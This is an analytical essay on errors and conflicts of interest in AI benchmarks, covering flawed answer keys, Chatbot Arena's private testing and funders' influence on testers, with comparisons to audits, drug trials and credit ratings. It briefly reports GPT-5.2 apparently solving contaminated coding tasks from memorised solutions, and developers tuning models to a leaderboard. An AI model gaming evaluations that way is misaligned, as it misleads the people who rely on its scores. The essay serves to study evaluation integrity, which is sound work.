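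One of the wrong answers concerned speculative decoding, a technique in which one language model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each word. If both are the same model, the acceptance rate should in theory be exactly 1. The key gave a rate below 1 because the question's author had treated small rounding differences between computer operations as part of the theory.

Many of the 1,143 revisions changed only the explanation that accompanies an answer, which does not affect scoring. The table gives scores on all text questions and on the subset where the auditors changed the question or the answer.

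| Model | All text questions: before | After | Corrected questions: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40% | 48% | 19% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39% | 47% | 20% | 50% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33% | 43% | 14% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30% | 39% | 14% | 48% |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30% | 38% | 14% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 36% | 8% | 47% |
| Grok 4.1 | 20% | 29% | 8% | 43% |

Scores rose by about 34 points on the corrected questions and about nine points overall, which implies that roughly a quarter of the text questions had errors that could affect a score. The models' ranking hardly changed. Alibaba's own model gained slightly less than the average, so the audit doesn't appear to have favoured it.

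The models' answers matched the faulty version of the key on 8–20% of these questions. Some faults were probably too small to change the answer, but a model can also match a wrong public answer by memorising it.

The audit may have made the test somewhat easier for AI models in general. Its experts could see where several models disagreed with the key, and an unsure expert may defer to the models. Zhai and colleagues point out that the models' stated confidence matched their accuracy much better after the corrections. This would happen if the new answers were right, but also if the experts had adopted the models' confident mistakes. The paper also reports DeepSeek's overall gain inconsistently, as 11.5 points in one place and 10.79 in another.

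### OpenAI checks a test it had curated

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks from real software projects. Its answer key is a set of automated tests for each task, and a model succeeds only if its code passes all of them. OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024 to filter out faulty tasks from an older one. Three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, from which OpenAI selected the 500.

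Many faults remained after that review. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks that its model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each task, and another team checked every fault they reported. The audit found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%), or 16% of the whole benchmark. A model that solved every sound task and no faulty one would score 84%. The best published score was already 80.9%, which left little room for honest improvement.

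The most common fault was a test that accepted only one way of writing the program. In one task, the tests require a function called "get_annotation", a name that does not appear in the instructions, so a working solution that uses a different name fails.

Such faults favor contaminated models, because a model trained on the original solution can supply an expected name that other models would have to guess from the instructions. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers considered almost impossible. In one, the model's written reasoning mentioned which version of the software had introduced an option that the task required but didn't state. A wrong key can therefore affect models' scores unequally and put a contaminated model ahead of a better one.

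In this audit, OpenAI looked at tasks that o3 often failed, so it would have missed tests that let bad solutions pass. It corrected this in a later audit of SWE-Bench Pro, the benchmark it had recommended as a replacement. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of 731 public tasks. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks under human supervision and judged 200 of them broken, while teams of five engineers judged 249 broken. The engineers chose incomplete tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, but the agents did so in only 4.1%. An audit that relies mostly on AI may therefore miss errors that inflate AI models' scores.

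OpenAI concluded that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro was broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. The best models had passed 80.3% of its tasks. If between 27% and 34% of the tasks were broken, at least 8 to 14 points of that score came from broken tasks.

OpenAI had a conflict of interest in retiring these tests. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that Anthropic's Claude models did better on software engineering benchmarks than their general level predicted, so a sceptic could suspect OpenAI of dismissing tests that suited a rival. But the tests are public, so Anthropic can check OpenAI's claim about the "get_annotation" task. OpenAI also disclosed that its own model was contaminated.

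### Checking a key without publishing it

OpenAI had most of the FrontierMath solutions and could compare them with its models' answers long before Epoch AI's review, though there is no public evidence that it found the errors this way. Google's engineers could not check the benchmark like this. A developer that knows which answers in the key are wrong can ignore the resulting failures when it decides what to improve, while its competitors may spend weeks trying to fix mistakes that their models never made.

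Epoch AI or another custodian could give every developer some of the same protection by comparing the key with answers from several companies' models, without showing the developers the key. If three models independently reach the same fifteen-digit answer and the key has a different one, a mathematician should check the problem. The models should come from different companies because a model is best at spotting errors in problems it can solve, so a review that used only OpenAI's models would tend to correct the problems those models get right. This method can't find errors that the models share with the key, or errors in problems that none of them can solve.

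An outside auditor can cover those cases with a random sample. The auditor gives each problem to a specialist without the answer, compares the specialist's solution with the key, and asks a second specialist to settle any disagreement. A small sample is enough to expose a bad key. With errors in 42% of the problems, a random sample of ten would have included about four faulty problems on average, and at least one more than 99% of the time. Showing that a key is good takes a larger sample. Finding no errors in 60 problems would only establish with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 5%. Checking 60 FrontierMath problems would be expensive but much cheaper than writing them. The auditor could publish the number and kinds of errors and keep the problems secret.

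The custodian can also publish a digital fingerprint of the key before testing starts. The fingerprint is a short code computed from the whole file and a long random string, which keeps anyone from recovering the answers by guessing. Changing a single digit in the file changes the fingerprint, so an auditor with access to the file could confirm that nobody had altered an answer after the scores came in, except through a correction in the public log. A fingerprint can't show whether the original answers were right, so it would supplement the sample check.

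Removed problems are easier to publish because they no longer affect any score. With OpenAI's consent, Epoch AI could release the twelve problems it dropped from FrontierMath and its reasons for removing them. Outsiders could then judge how its reviewers had decided what counted as an error.

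## Leaderboards and testing firms with business ties to developers

On Chatbot Arena, the best-known public ranking of AI models, visitors type a question, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer, so there is no answer key to audit. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started the site in 2023. Arena, the company that now runs it (formerly LMArena), sells services to some of the developers whose models it ranks.

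### From votes to a ranking

Arena ranks models with the Bradley-Terry model, also common in sports rankings, because a simple count of wins would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. It gives each model i a strength πᵢ and assumes that i beats j with probability πᵢ/(πᵢ + πⱼ). A program finds the strengths that best fit all the votes and converts them to a scale like that of chess ratings. On this scale, a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the votes against its rival, and one with a 10-point lead about 51%.

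The formula can also rank models that voters have never compared directly. If A wins 64% of its votes against B, and B wins 64% against C, A leads C by 200 points and should win about 76% of the time. This works only if voters ask similar kinds of questions throughout and shared opponents connect all the models. The ranking measures what voters like, so a model can climb by giving more appealing answers even if they are no more accurate.

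### Private versions and unequal data

*The Leaderboard Illusion* examined about two million of these contests, which involved 243 models between January 2024 and April 2025. Several of its authors work for Cohere, a developer with models on the leaderboard. They disclose this and explain that they started investigating after one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in too few contests.

The researchers found that some developers tested many unreleased versions under code names and published only the score of the version they preferred. Between January and March 2025, they counted 27 unreleased versions from Meta and 10 from Google, and another 16 from Meta on a separate leaderboard for models that interpret images. They identified the makers by asking the models who made them, so some attributions may be wrong. But LMArena confirmed it had helped Meta test Llama 4 before release, according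 to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, an article from the news site 404 Media.

To see what a developer could gain, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. That gap is only about 1.1 standard errors, so chance could explain it. The researchers also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. That gap is about 2.2 standard errors, so voters probably preferred one version. In either case, a developer that could hide the lower score would gain several places.

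Each contest also gives developers a real user's question. A developer that runs its own model sees every question users ask it, while one whose model runs on another company's servers could request only 20% of the data. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%. Developers of proprietary models received 61.4%, those of 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, received 29.7%, and those of 41 fully open-source models received 8.9%.

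The imbalance looks smaller per model. The remaining 119 models were proprietary, so the average proprietary model received about 1.4 times as much data as the average open-weight one. Companies differed much more. On their busiest days, models from OpenAI and Google took part in as many as 34% of contests, while models from the startup Reka never took part in more than 3.3%.

Old questions are useful because people repeat them. Of the questions asked in December 2024, 7.3% came up again word for word in January. To estimate the advantage, the researchers trained three copies of a small Cohere model on equal amounts of data, varying the share that came from Arena. They compared each copy with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 Arena questions, using GPT-4o as the judge.

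| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112% in relative terms. Scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, fell slightly, so the extra Arena data hadn't made the model more knowledgeable. The data may still have made it better at conversation, which MMLU doesn't measure.

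The researchers also found that LMArena had almost stopped showing voters 205 of the 243 models, though its official list of retired models contained only 47. A retired model's score can become misleading if voters later start asking different kinds of questions. In a simulation with four invented models, retiring one halfway through changed the ranking of all four. Retirements can therefore distort rankings, but nobody has shown how much they distorted the real leaderboard. They affected proprietary and open-weight models at fairly similar rates, 80% and 88%.

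### How much the private tests were worth

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes much of this. LMArena published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024 and says any developer could submit as many versions as its capacity allowed. By its count, it tested nine versions for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. The researchers saw no private models from academic laboratories, but academics may not have known about the option or may have had nothing to test.

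The main disagreement is over how much private testing raises a score. LMArena puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes, and says it shrinks towards zero as new votes arrive. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports much larger gains, with 50 points for 20 versions in its simulation and 100 points for only ten in a summary elsewhere in the paper. LMArena objects that the researchers chose the simulation's spread of scores arbitrarily.

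LMArena's figure is about what luck alone would produce. With 3,000 votes, a rating has a standard error of about six points, so the best of 50 equally good versions would score about 14 points too high. A gain of 50 points from 20 versions requires a spread of about 27 points, so voters must actually prefer some versions to others. New votes remove only the part of a gain that comes from luck.

LMArena regards finding the most popular version of a model as a benefit to everyone, because users get a model they prefer. That defence is fair if readers take the score as a measure of popularity with Arena's voters, but less convincing if they take it as a measure of general ability. This is because a company with 27 attempts is more likely to find a version that voters like than an equally able rival with one attempt.

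LMArena and the researchers nearly agree on the share of open models. LMArena complained that the researchers had put it at 8.8%, when the true figure was 40.9%, but the 8.8% covers only fully open-source models. The researchers' total is 38.6% when open-weight models are included.

LMArena's objection to the training experiment is stronger. No human voted in it, so it doesn't show that a model would climb the real leaderboard by 112%, or at all. ArenaHard's results have a 98.6% correlation with the leaderboard's, but the correlation could be weaker for a model trained specifically on Arena questions. The experiment also can't show what OpenAI or Google did with their data. But Bansal and Maini say the developers of Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models, trained them on Arena conversations to raise their ratings, which suggests that the advantage is more than hypothetical.

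### The Llama 4 Maverick episode

The best evidence of a misleading score on Chatbot Arena involves Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Meta released the model for anyone to download in early April 2025, and it appeared in second place on the leaderboard. Users were puzzled because it seemed worse than models ranked below it. The version Meta had submitted to the leaderboard was "optimized for conversationality" and differed from the one people could download.

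LMArena published more than 2,000 of the contests so that people could see what voters preferred. In a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, it said that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised to appeal to human voters. It also added the downloadable version to the leaderboard, where it ranked around 32nd.

A difference of 30 places is far too large to blame on luck. This effect on a published ranking is documented, whereas *The Leaderboard Illusion* had to estimate the effects of most of the practices it describes. Meta did not hide the customisation completely, since the submitted model had "Experimental" in its name, and LMArena attributed the problem to the two companies interpreting its policy differently. But most people who saw the ranking would have assumed that they could use the model in second place.

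The episode also shows that a developer doesn't need to be a paying customer to get a misleading score. LMArena's rules were too loose to prevent one, and it didn't start selling its evaluation service until September 2025, five months later.

Other complaints about the leaderboard rest on personal experience. The Decoder reports that Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI engineer, became suspicious when a Gemini model ranked far ahead of all others but performed less well than its rank implied when he used it. He also noticed that some small models with little world knowledge ranked near the top. One person's impressions can't show why a model ranked highly, and Karpathy's needs may differ from those of the average voter.

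### Arena's new rules and new customers

Arena has since closed the loophole that Meta used. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a developer that wants an early score must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. A developer also can't stop a test of a released model once the test has started.

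The rules for unreleased models have changed less. Developers may still test several versions, see the results privately and withdraw any version they like. *The Leaderboard Illusion* recommended that Arena publish every score permanently and limit each developer to perhaps three versions at a time. Arena adopted neither proposal, though it now keeps a public list of retired models.

LMArena also labels the score of any model it tested anonymously as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after release. In 2025, it planned to do this only for developers that tested more than ten versions in parallel, and to require 2,000 new votes. The current policy is stricter because it covers all developers, but vaguer because it requires only "enough" votes. New votes deal with lucky scores, but they don't help a rival that had fewer chances to find out what voters like.

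Much of the work that Arena's volunteers do helps developers test unreleased models. Up to 80% of contests can include an unreleased model, and Arena shares conversations from these contests with the developer to help it improve the model.

The company now sells developers and other businesses a more detailed analysis of how models perform with Arena's users. According to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026), annualised revenue from the service rose from $30 million in December 2025 to $100 million in June 2026. Customers pay for what they use, so a dissatisfied developer can cut its spending quickly, which gives it more influence than it would have under a long contract.

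Some of the investors have conflicts of interest too. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports that Lightspeed and Khosla Ventures led a funding round in October that valued Arena at $3.1 billion. Lightspeed has also invested in Anthropic, and Khosla Ventures was an early investor in OpenAI.

No published evidence shows that a paying customer has received a better ranking. Arena could favour a customer without altering votes, however, because it regularly makes reasonable decisions that move scores. In September 2026, for example, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reported a change to the formula for measuring how well AI agents respond to correction. The old formula gave a model credit for fixing a mistake after a user complained, but none for getting the task right at the start. Arena changed it in part because it didn't capture an advantage of the newest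 leading models.

The change makes sense, and Arena explained it publicly to "the community and our customers". But it probably helped the companies with the strongest models, which are also likely to be its largest customers. Outsiders can check some decisions like this because Arena has published its ranking software and part of its data. They can't check the private tests in the same way because, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion*, LMArena removed contests with unreleased models from the data it published.

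### Firms that sell training data and run private tests

Arena's chief executive told reporters that the company competes "for the same dollar" as Scale AI, Surge and Mercor. Those three supply people who write training examples and judge models' answers. Scale AI also runs the SEAL leaderboards, which rank models on private questions, partly using expert judges. It could therefore help a developer train a model and then grade that model.

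Bansal and Maini describe several ways this could bias a ranking. The firm could write a test that suits its client's strengths, or use similar questions in the training data and the test. Even if it keeps the questions separate, the same experts may write the training examples and later judge the answers, and they would tend to prefer models that had learned their style. Maini himself also works in the industry, at DatologyAI, a company that curates training data.

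Their experiment with GPT-4o and Claude as the two firms' experts gives a rough idea of the possible effect. In ratings based on the judges' preferences, GPT-4o put the model trained on GPT-4o's answers 7 points ahead, while Claude put it 81 points behind. Switching judges therefore moved the gap by 88 points, and developers boast about leads of 5 to 20. The experiment did not measure bias at any real company, and two honest judges with different tastes could also disagree by that much.

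Scale AI's website listed OpenAI and Cohere as customers while the company was ranking their models, but Bansal and Maini saw no sign of favouritism in its SEAL rankings. They recommend that testing firms publish a statement of their financial ties and keep their testing staff separate from the staff who serve clients, as banks must do in similar situations.

Scale AI's position became more awkward in June 2025, when Meta paid about $14.3 billion for a 49% stake. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to run Meta's AI work. Reuters reported within days that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to end its contracts. Google would have had good reason to worry about confidential training data regardless of its view of the leaderboards.

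A separate testing division can manage a conflict of interest with one customer among many, but it is a weaker safeguard when a ranked developer owns nearly half the company. There is no public evidence that Meta's stake has changed a ranking. Anyone could look for an effect by comparing how Meta's models ranked on Scale's SEAL leaderboards and on other organisations' tests, before and after the deal. A sudden improvement on Scale's tests alone would be suspicious, though with so few models it would have to be large to rule out chance.

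### What xAI's payment to Epoch AI bought

xAI gave Epoch AI a fee and computing credits for testing Grok 4 in July 2025, with no nondisclosure agreement and no limit on what Epoch AI could publish. This support doesn't seem to have led to lenient treatment, since Epoch AI published a Tier 4 score of one problem out of 48.

Epoch AI treated Grok 4 more harshly than usual in one respect. Network errors and timeouts affected eight of the 48 problems, and Epoch AI sent those straight to scoring, which generally meant marking them wrong. After similar trouble with Google's Gemini models, it had retried each problem at least ten times. Epoch AI explained that the Grok 4 test was highly time-sensitive. The errors probably lowered Grok 4's score only slightly, since it solved just one of the other 40 problems, but a stronger model could have lost several points.

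xAI did influence the test conditions on Tier 4. Epoch AI normally sets no limit on the length of a model's reply, but it followed xAI's advice to set one of 128,000 tokens. A limit is unlikely to have raised the score unfairly, and Epoch AI disclosed it. In another test, though, a client's technical advice could be worth more than a bribe. Developers do know how to run their own models properly, so a tester can't sensibly refuse all advice. It can publish the advice it takes and also run the model under its standard settings, as Epoch AI did for Grok 4 on Tiers 1–3.

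The right to publish every result matters most, because it prevents selective reporting. Without a nondisclosure agreement, the evaluator can tell readers who paid. Computing credits are less worrying than a fee if the test uses them up, since the evaluator doesn't profit from them. Epoch AI's notice doesn't state the size of the fee, so readers can't judge how much Epoch AI had to lose by disappointing xAI. Offering every developer the same test at a fixed price would also help, as would allowing enough time to repeat failed runs.

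A company's contracts can restrict testers even when they take no money from it. In *IB²*, Stenstrom, Vasantharajan and Sathianathan (2026) tested one model through a hosting company they couldn't name because its terms of service prohibit benchmarking. They published the score anyway, but acknowledge that outsiders can't repeat the test.

### Tests that developers write and own

Some developers create benchmarks themselves. OpenAI's GDPval, released in September 2025, covers 44 occupations, with tasks such as writing a legal brief or a nursing plan. Experts compare a model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. OpenAI hired professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to write the 1,320 tasks and published 220 of them.

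Few universities or non-profits could afford a project like this. Developers also know what their customers ask for and where their models fail, which helps them choose realistic tasks. If only outsiders wrote benchmarks, they would probably include more exam questions and fewer spreadsheet tasks, because exam questions are much cheaper to write and grade.

OpenAI's models haven't always come first on its own benchmarks. When OpenAI released GDPval, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 ranked first, ahead of GPT-5. An earlier Claude model also led when OpenAI launched SWE-Lancer, which uses freelance programming jobs, and PaperBench, which tests whether models can reproduce research papers. OpenAI could easily have avoided these results if it had wanted to rig the tests.

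The greater risk comes after release, when the owner starts using the test to guide its work. On GDPval, GPT-5 matched or beat the professionals in 38.8% of comparisons, and in December 2025 OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2. OpenAI had the full set of tasks and its experts' judgements, while its competitors had only the published part, so it had an opportunity to tune its model to the test. The newer model may also simply be much better at office work, and the two scores can't show whether OpenAI tuned it.

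*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, recommends that governments and philanthropists fund continuous testing outside the leading AI companies. It lists RAND among the organisations already doing such work, so RAND could benefit from the recommendation. An outside group could make GDPval more trustworthy without replacing it. The group could write a few hundred new tasks for the same occupations, keep them from every developer, and check whether GPT-5.2's lead over GPT-5 was as large on those tasks.

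## Experiments and reviews from other fields on who pays the tester

Nobody seems to have randomly assigned AI benchmarks to different funders and compared the scores. Researchers have come closer to such an experiment in studies of pollution audits, drug trials, expert advice and bond ratings, where the judge often has a financial reason to favour one answer.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The strongest evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, its more polluting factories have had to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the state regulator. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its licence for a false report, but the plants chose and paid the auditors. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly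 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

For the experiment in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) took all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly placed about half of them under a new system. It had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, so it couldn't shop for a lenient one.
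2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat checks. The least accurate quarter received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half 52,500.

The researchers also ordered repeat checks at some plants under the old system, whose auditors didn't expect them. For airborne particles, those auditors had reported 7% of plants above the legal limit, but the repeat checks found 59% above it. Auditors tended to report readings slightly below the limit, presumably because these were unlikely to attract attention. The table gives the share of particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit.

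| | Auditors' reports | Repeat checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors in the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this to about 5%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants in the new one, so the improvement didn't come from recruiting more honest auditors.

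Emissions from plants in the new system also fell by 0.21 standard deviations. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the researchers' own network, gives the drop as 28%. The size of this drop is less certain than the result for false reports, because a few very dirty plants in the old system account for part of it. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11 standard deviations. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which faced the greatest risk of severe punishment because the regulator usually saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's power, for extreme violations.

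The researchers tested the four parts as a package, so the separate effect of each is unknown. Reported pollution rose by 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy payments began, which suggests that the payments helped, but this comparison was over time, not randomised. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. An auditor known for leniency would still attract customers if assignment were not random, and a plant could secretly pay its assigned auditor for a good report if there were no repeat checks.

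An independent re-run is the closest AI equivalent of a repeat check. It can be more exact, because a tester can put the same questions to the same model, whereas a factory's emissions change from day to day. But the model tested has to be the one that was released. Meta entered a specially tuned version of Llama 4 Maverick on Chatbot Arena, much as plants in Gujarat, which knew when the auditor was coming, could have run their pollution controls harder that day. An evaluator could avoid this by testing the released model without notice, through an ordinary customer account.

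Repeat checks can also make a private AI benchmark less informative, because every run on a developer's own servers exposes the problems again. The checks in Gujarat didn't have this drawback, since sampling a factory's waste water doesn't make the next sample less informative. Repeating a fifth of all benchmark runs would add to the exposure, except for models that the evaluator can download and run itself.

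Random assignment would be harder to copy in AI evaluation. The experiment had hundreds of plants and, in its first year, 42 audit firms, whereas there are far fewer leading AI developers and few evaluators who can test their models well. Even with random assignment and a fixed fee, an evaluator would soon be assigned the same developer again and might want its goodwill, for example to get early access to the next model. Developers can also generally decline to take part in a benchmark, while Gujarat's regulator could close a plant that refused an audit.

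AI evaluators may also have much less misconduct to correct. Many of Gujarat's auditors appear to have invented readings, and there is no comparable evidence about AI evaluators. When Epoch AI re-ran GPQA to check seven developers' own scores, the average difference was only about one point. A similar reform in AI would mainly guard against subtler influence, such as generous test conditions, and the Gujarat experiment can't show how well it would do that.

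Gujarat's regulator has used software to assign auditors at random since March 2015, according to J-PAL. India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules that require random assignment but leave the size and payment of fees to later guidelines. The rules also mention audits that a company assigns itself, so it is unclear how widely random assignment will apply. A country that adopts random assignment without the other three parts can't count on an 80% fall in false reports.

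### Drug trials paid for by the manufacturer

Medicine has the largest body of evidence on funding, though most of it isn't experimental. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a review by Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, covers 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37), so if 50 of 100 other studies found that it worked, about 64 of 100 sponsored ones would. They were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). Cochrane rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions.

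The usual checks of study quality didn't explain the gap. Reviewers look at how a trial assigned patients to treatments, how many dropped out, whether the researchers left out planned outcomes, and whether patients and doctors knew who was getting which drug. Sponsored studies did as well as the others on most of these measures and better on the last. Lisa Bero, who co-wrote the review, complained in Medical Xpress (2017) that no standard tool listed industry sponsorship itself as a risk of bias.

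These checks assess how well a trial answers its question, but a sponsor can also choose the question. Andreas Lundh, the review's lead author, told ScienceNordic that a company may test its new drug against an outdated one, or against a competitor's drug at too low a dose. *The Impact of Industry Funding on Randomized Controlled Trials of Biologic Therapies* similarly found that, among 157 trials from leading journals, the industry-funded ones were more likely to compare the drug with a placebo or with nothing.

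In AI benchmarking, a funder could similarly ask for problems that suit its own model, or a rival's model could be run on a small computing budget. An audit of the answer key would not reveal either one.

The Cochrane figures can't show that money caused the difference, because companies might pay for trials of better drugs. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) addresses this problem by comparing differently funded trials of the same pairs of psychiatric drugs. For example, Wyeth's antidepressant Effexor did better than Eli Lilly's Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, but in only one of three with other funding. A gap that large would arise by chance about 12% of the time, so one pair of drugs proves little. Across 509 published trials, a drug's average advantage over the weakest treatment in its trial was 0.35 standard deviations. Sponsorship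 by the manufacturer added 0.17, about half of that average.

Most of this effect probably came from unpublished trials. Sponsors were more likely to publish a trial if their own drug had done well. Oostrom estimated that publishing every trial would reduce the sponsorship effect by 50% to 90%, depending on how many results remain hidden. These rough figures assume the hidden trials resemble the unpublished ones Oostrom could find. Differences in dosage, trial length and patients explained almost none of the effect, although sponsors can influence many details that the data don't record.

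The effect shrank after 2005, when leading medical journals began to refuse trials that researchers had not registered before enrolling patients. Disclosure laws and publishing habits were changing at about the same time, so registration may not be the only cause.

Some studies find no effect of funding. *Inadequate Reporting of Cointerventions, Other Methodological Factors, and Treatment Estimates* found practically no link between industry funding and the size of the reported benefit in cardiovascular trials. But companies had funded 88% of those trials, so the study had few independent ones for comparison and could have missed a real difference.

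A computer can mark a fifteen-digit answer objectively, which prevents a biased marker from changing an AI score, but this doesn't make AI scores safer than drug trials from a funder who chooses which tests to run or which scores to publish. All of Oostrom's trials were double-blind, so the psychiatrists who rated patients' depression weren't supposed to know which drug each patient was taking, and the sponsored drugs still looked better.

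Registration would be harder to enforce in AI than in drug trials. A drug trial involves hospitals and patients for weeks or months, so a company can hardly finish one in secret and then register it as a new plan. A developer with its own copy of a benchmark can run it privately, see the score and then register its plan to take the test. Registration would work better if the developer had no copy and had to request each run from a custodian, who could count the attempts.

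### Advisers who disclose a conflict

Laboratory experiments suggest that disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice worse. Disclosure is nonetheless the most common remedy for such conflicts, and critics of the FrontierMath arrangement demanded it.

In the best-known experiment, advisers helped other people estimate the value of coins in a jar. The advisers could examine the jar closely, while the estimators saw it only briefly from a distance. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was high, and the experimenters told some of the estimators about this. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reports that disclosure led advisers to exaggerate more, and that the estimators did not discount the advice enough to make up for it.

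The researchers propose that advisers who have disclosed a conflict of interest may feel morally entitled to exaggerate, or may exaggerate to offset the discount they expect the listener to apply. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reports evidence for both explanations from further experiments.

Suppose an AI evaluator with a conflict of interest would normally inflate a score by two points. After disclosing its funding, it inflates the score by five points and readers subtract two. They now overestimate the model by three points instead of two, so the disclosure has left them worse off. If they had subtracted four points, they would have overestimated it by only one, and the disclosure would have helped them.

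Later experiments had more mixed results. The advisers in the original experiment couldn't refuse the conflict, but an organisation can often turn down a client, and having to disclose the money gives it a reason to do so. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge that disclosure sometimes works better when advisers face feedback, sanctions or social norms. They doubt these results apply outside the laboratory, because the successful experiments made it unrealistically obvious that the adviser was lying on purpose. Their doubt seems justified for AI evaluators, who are more likely to choose the more generous of two defensible settings than to invent a score.

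Deck and Tracy (2020), in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, repeated the coin-jar experiment with advisers who had a reputation to protect. They conclude that compulsory disclosure can still make the bias worse, and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. In AI testing, competition could instead increase bias, because the paying client is often the developer and not the person who relies on the score.

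An evaluator with a fixed answer key has much less freedom than the advisers in these experiments, who could name any figure. The experiments are a better guide to tests in which experts or other models judge the answers, since a judge can score each answer a little more generously.

The experiments also measure only how disclosure affects people who use the advice, and not its value to contributors such as the FrontierMath mathematicians.

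Readers can better judge how much to discount a result if they know what the funder did. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for reporting medical trials, asks researchers to describe the funder's role in the design, conduct, analysis and reporting. One of its example statements discloses that the drug company Merck took part in all four. Epoch AI's first footnote about FrontierMath, which thanked OpenAI for its "support", would have fallen far short of this standard.

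### Bond ratings before and after issuers paid

Professional investors seem to discount biased ratings better than the estimators in the coin-jar experiments did. A few rating agencies charge investors instead of issuers. *Ratings Quality and Borrowing Choice* (Badoer, Demiroglu and James, 2019) found that investors demand higher interest on a bond when the issuer-paid rating is more favourable than the investor-paid one. Investors in such bonds can compare the two ratings, but readers of AI scores often have no second assessment to compare.

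In July 1974, Standard & Poor's (S&P) switched from charging investors for its ratings of company bonds to charging issuers, as its competitor Moody's had done for four years. The switch created something close to an experiment. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds between 1971 and 1978. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's before the switch and about the same afterwards. Because both agencies rated the same bonds, a general improvement in the bonds can't explain the rise in S&P's ratings relative to Moody's.

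S&P's ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average, which lowered the interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points and saved a typical issuer $51,000 a year. Ratings rose only for bonds that were likely to bring S&P higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. If S&P had simply changed its method, all its ratings should have moved.

The study shows that payment by issuers raised ratings. It doesn't show that the ratings became less accurate, because S&P may have been too strict before. *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings* (Lucas, 2023) argues that critics are wrong to assume ratings would become more accurate if issuers stopped paying. Investors have interests too, and a benchmark paid for by AI customers could likewise favour whatever those customers already use.

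Regulation may matter as well as who pays. Credit rating agencies paid by investors used to change their ratings earlier than those paid by issuers. Berwart, Guidolin and Milidonis (2013), in *An Empirical Analysis of Changes in the Relative Timeliness*, found that this lead weakened after American reforms between 2002 and 2006. Issuers still paid most agencies, so the timing of ratings could evidently change without a new payment model, although the study can't prove that the reforms caused the change.

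Ownership seems to have its own effect. *Does it matter who owns Moody's?* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2015) studied two investors, Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors, which together owned about 23.5% of Moody's from 2001 to 2010. Moody's gave better ratings than S&P did to companies in which these two had important investments, especially large and long-standing ones. Arena has similar ties to investors in Anthropic and OpenAI, but its scores depend on public votes, which leave less room for favouritism than a rating committee's opinion does.

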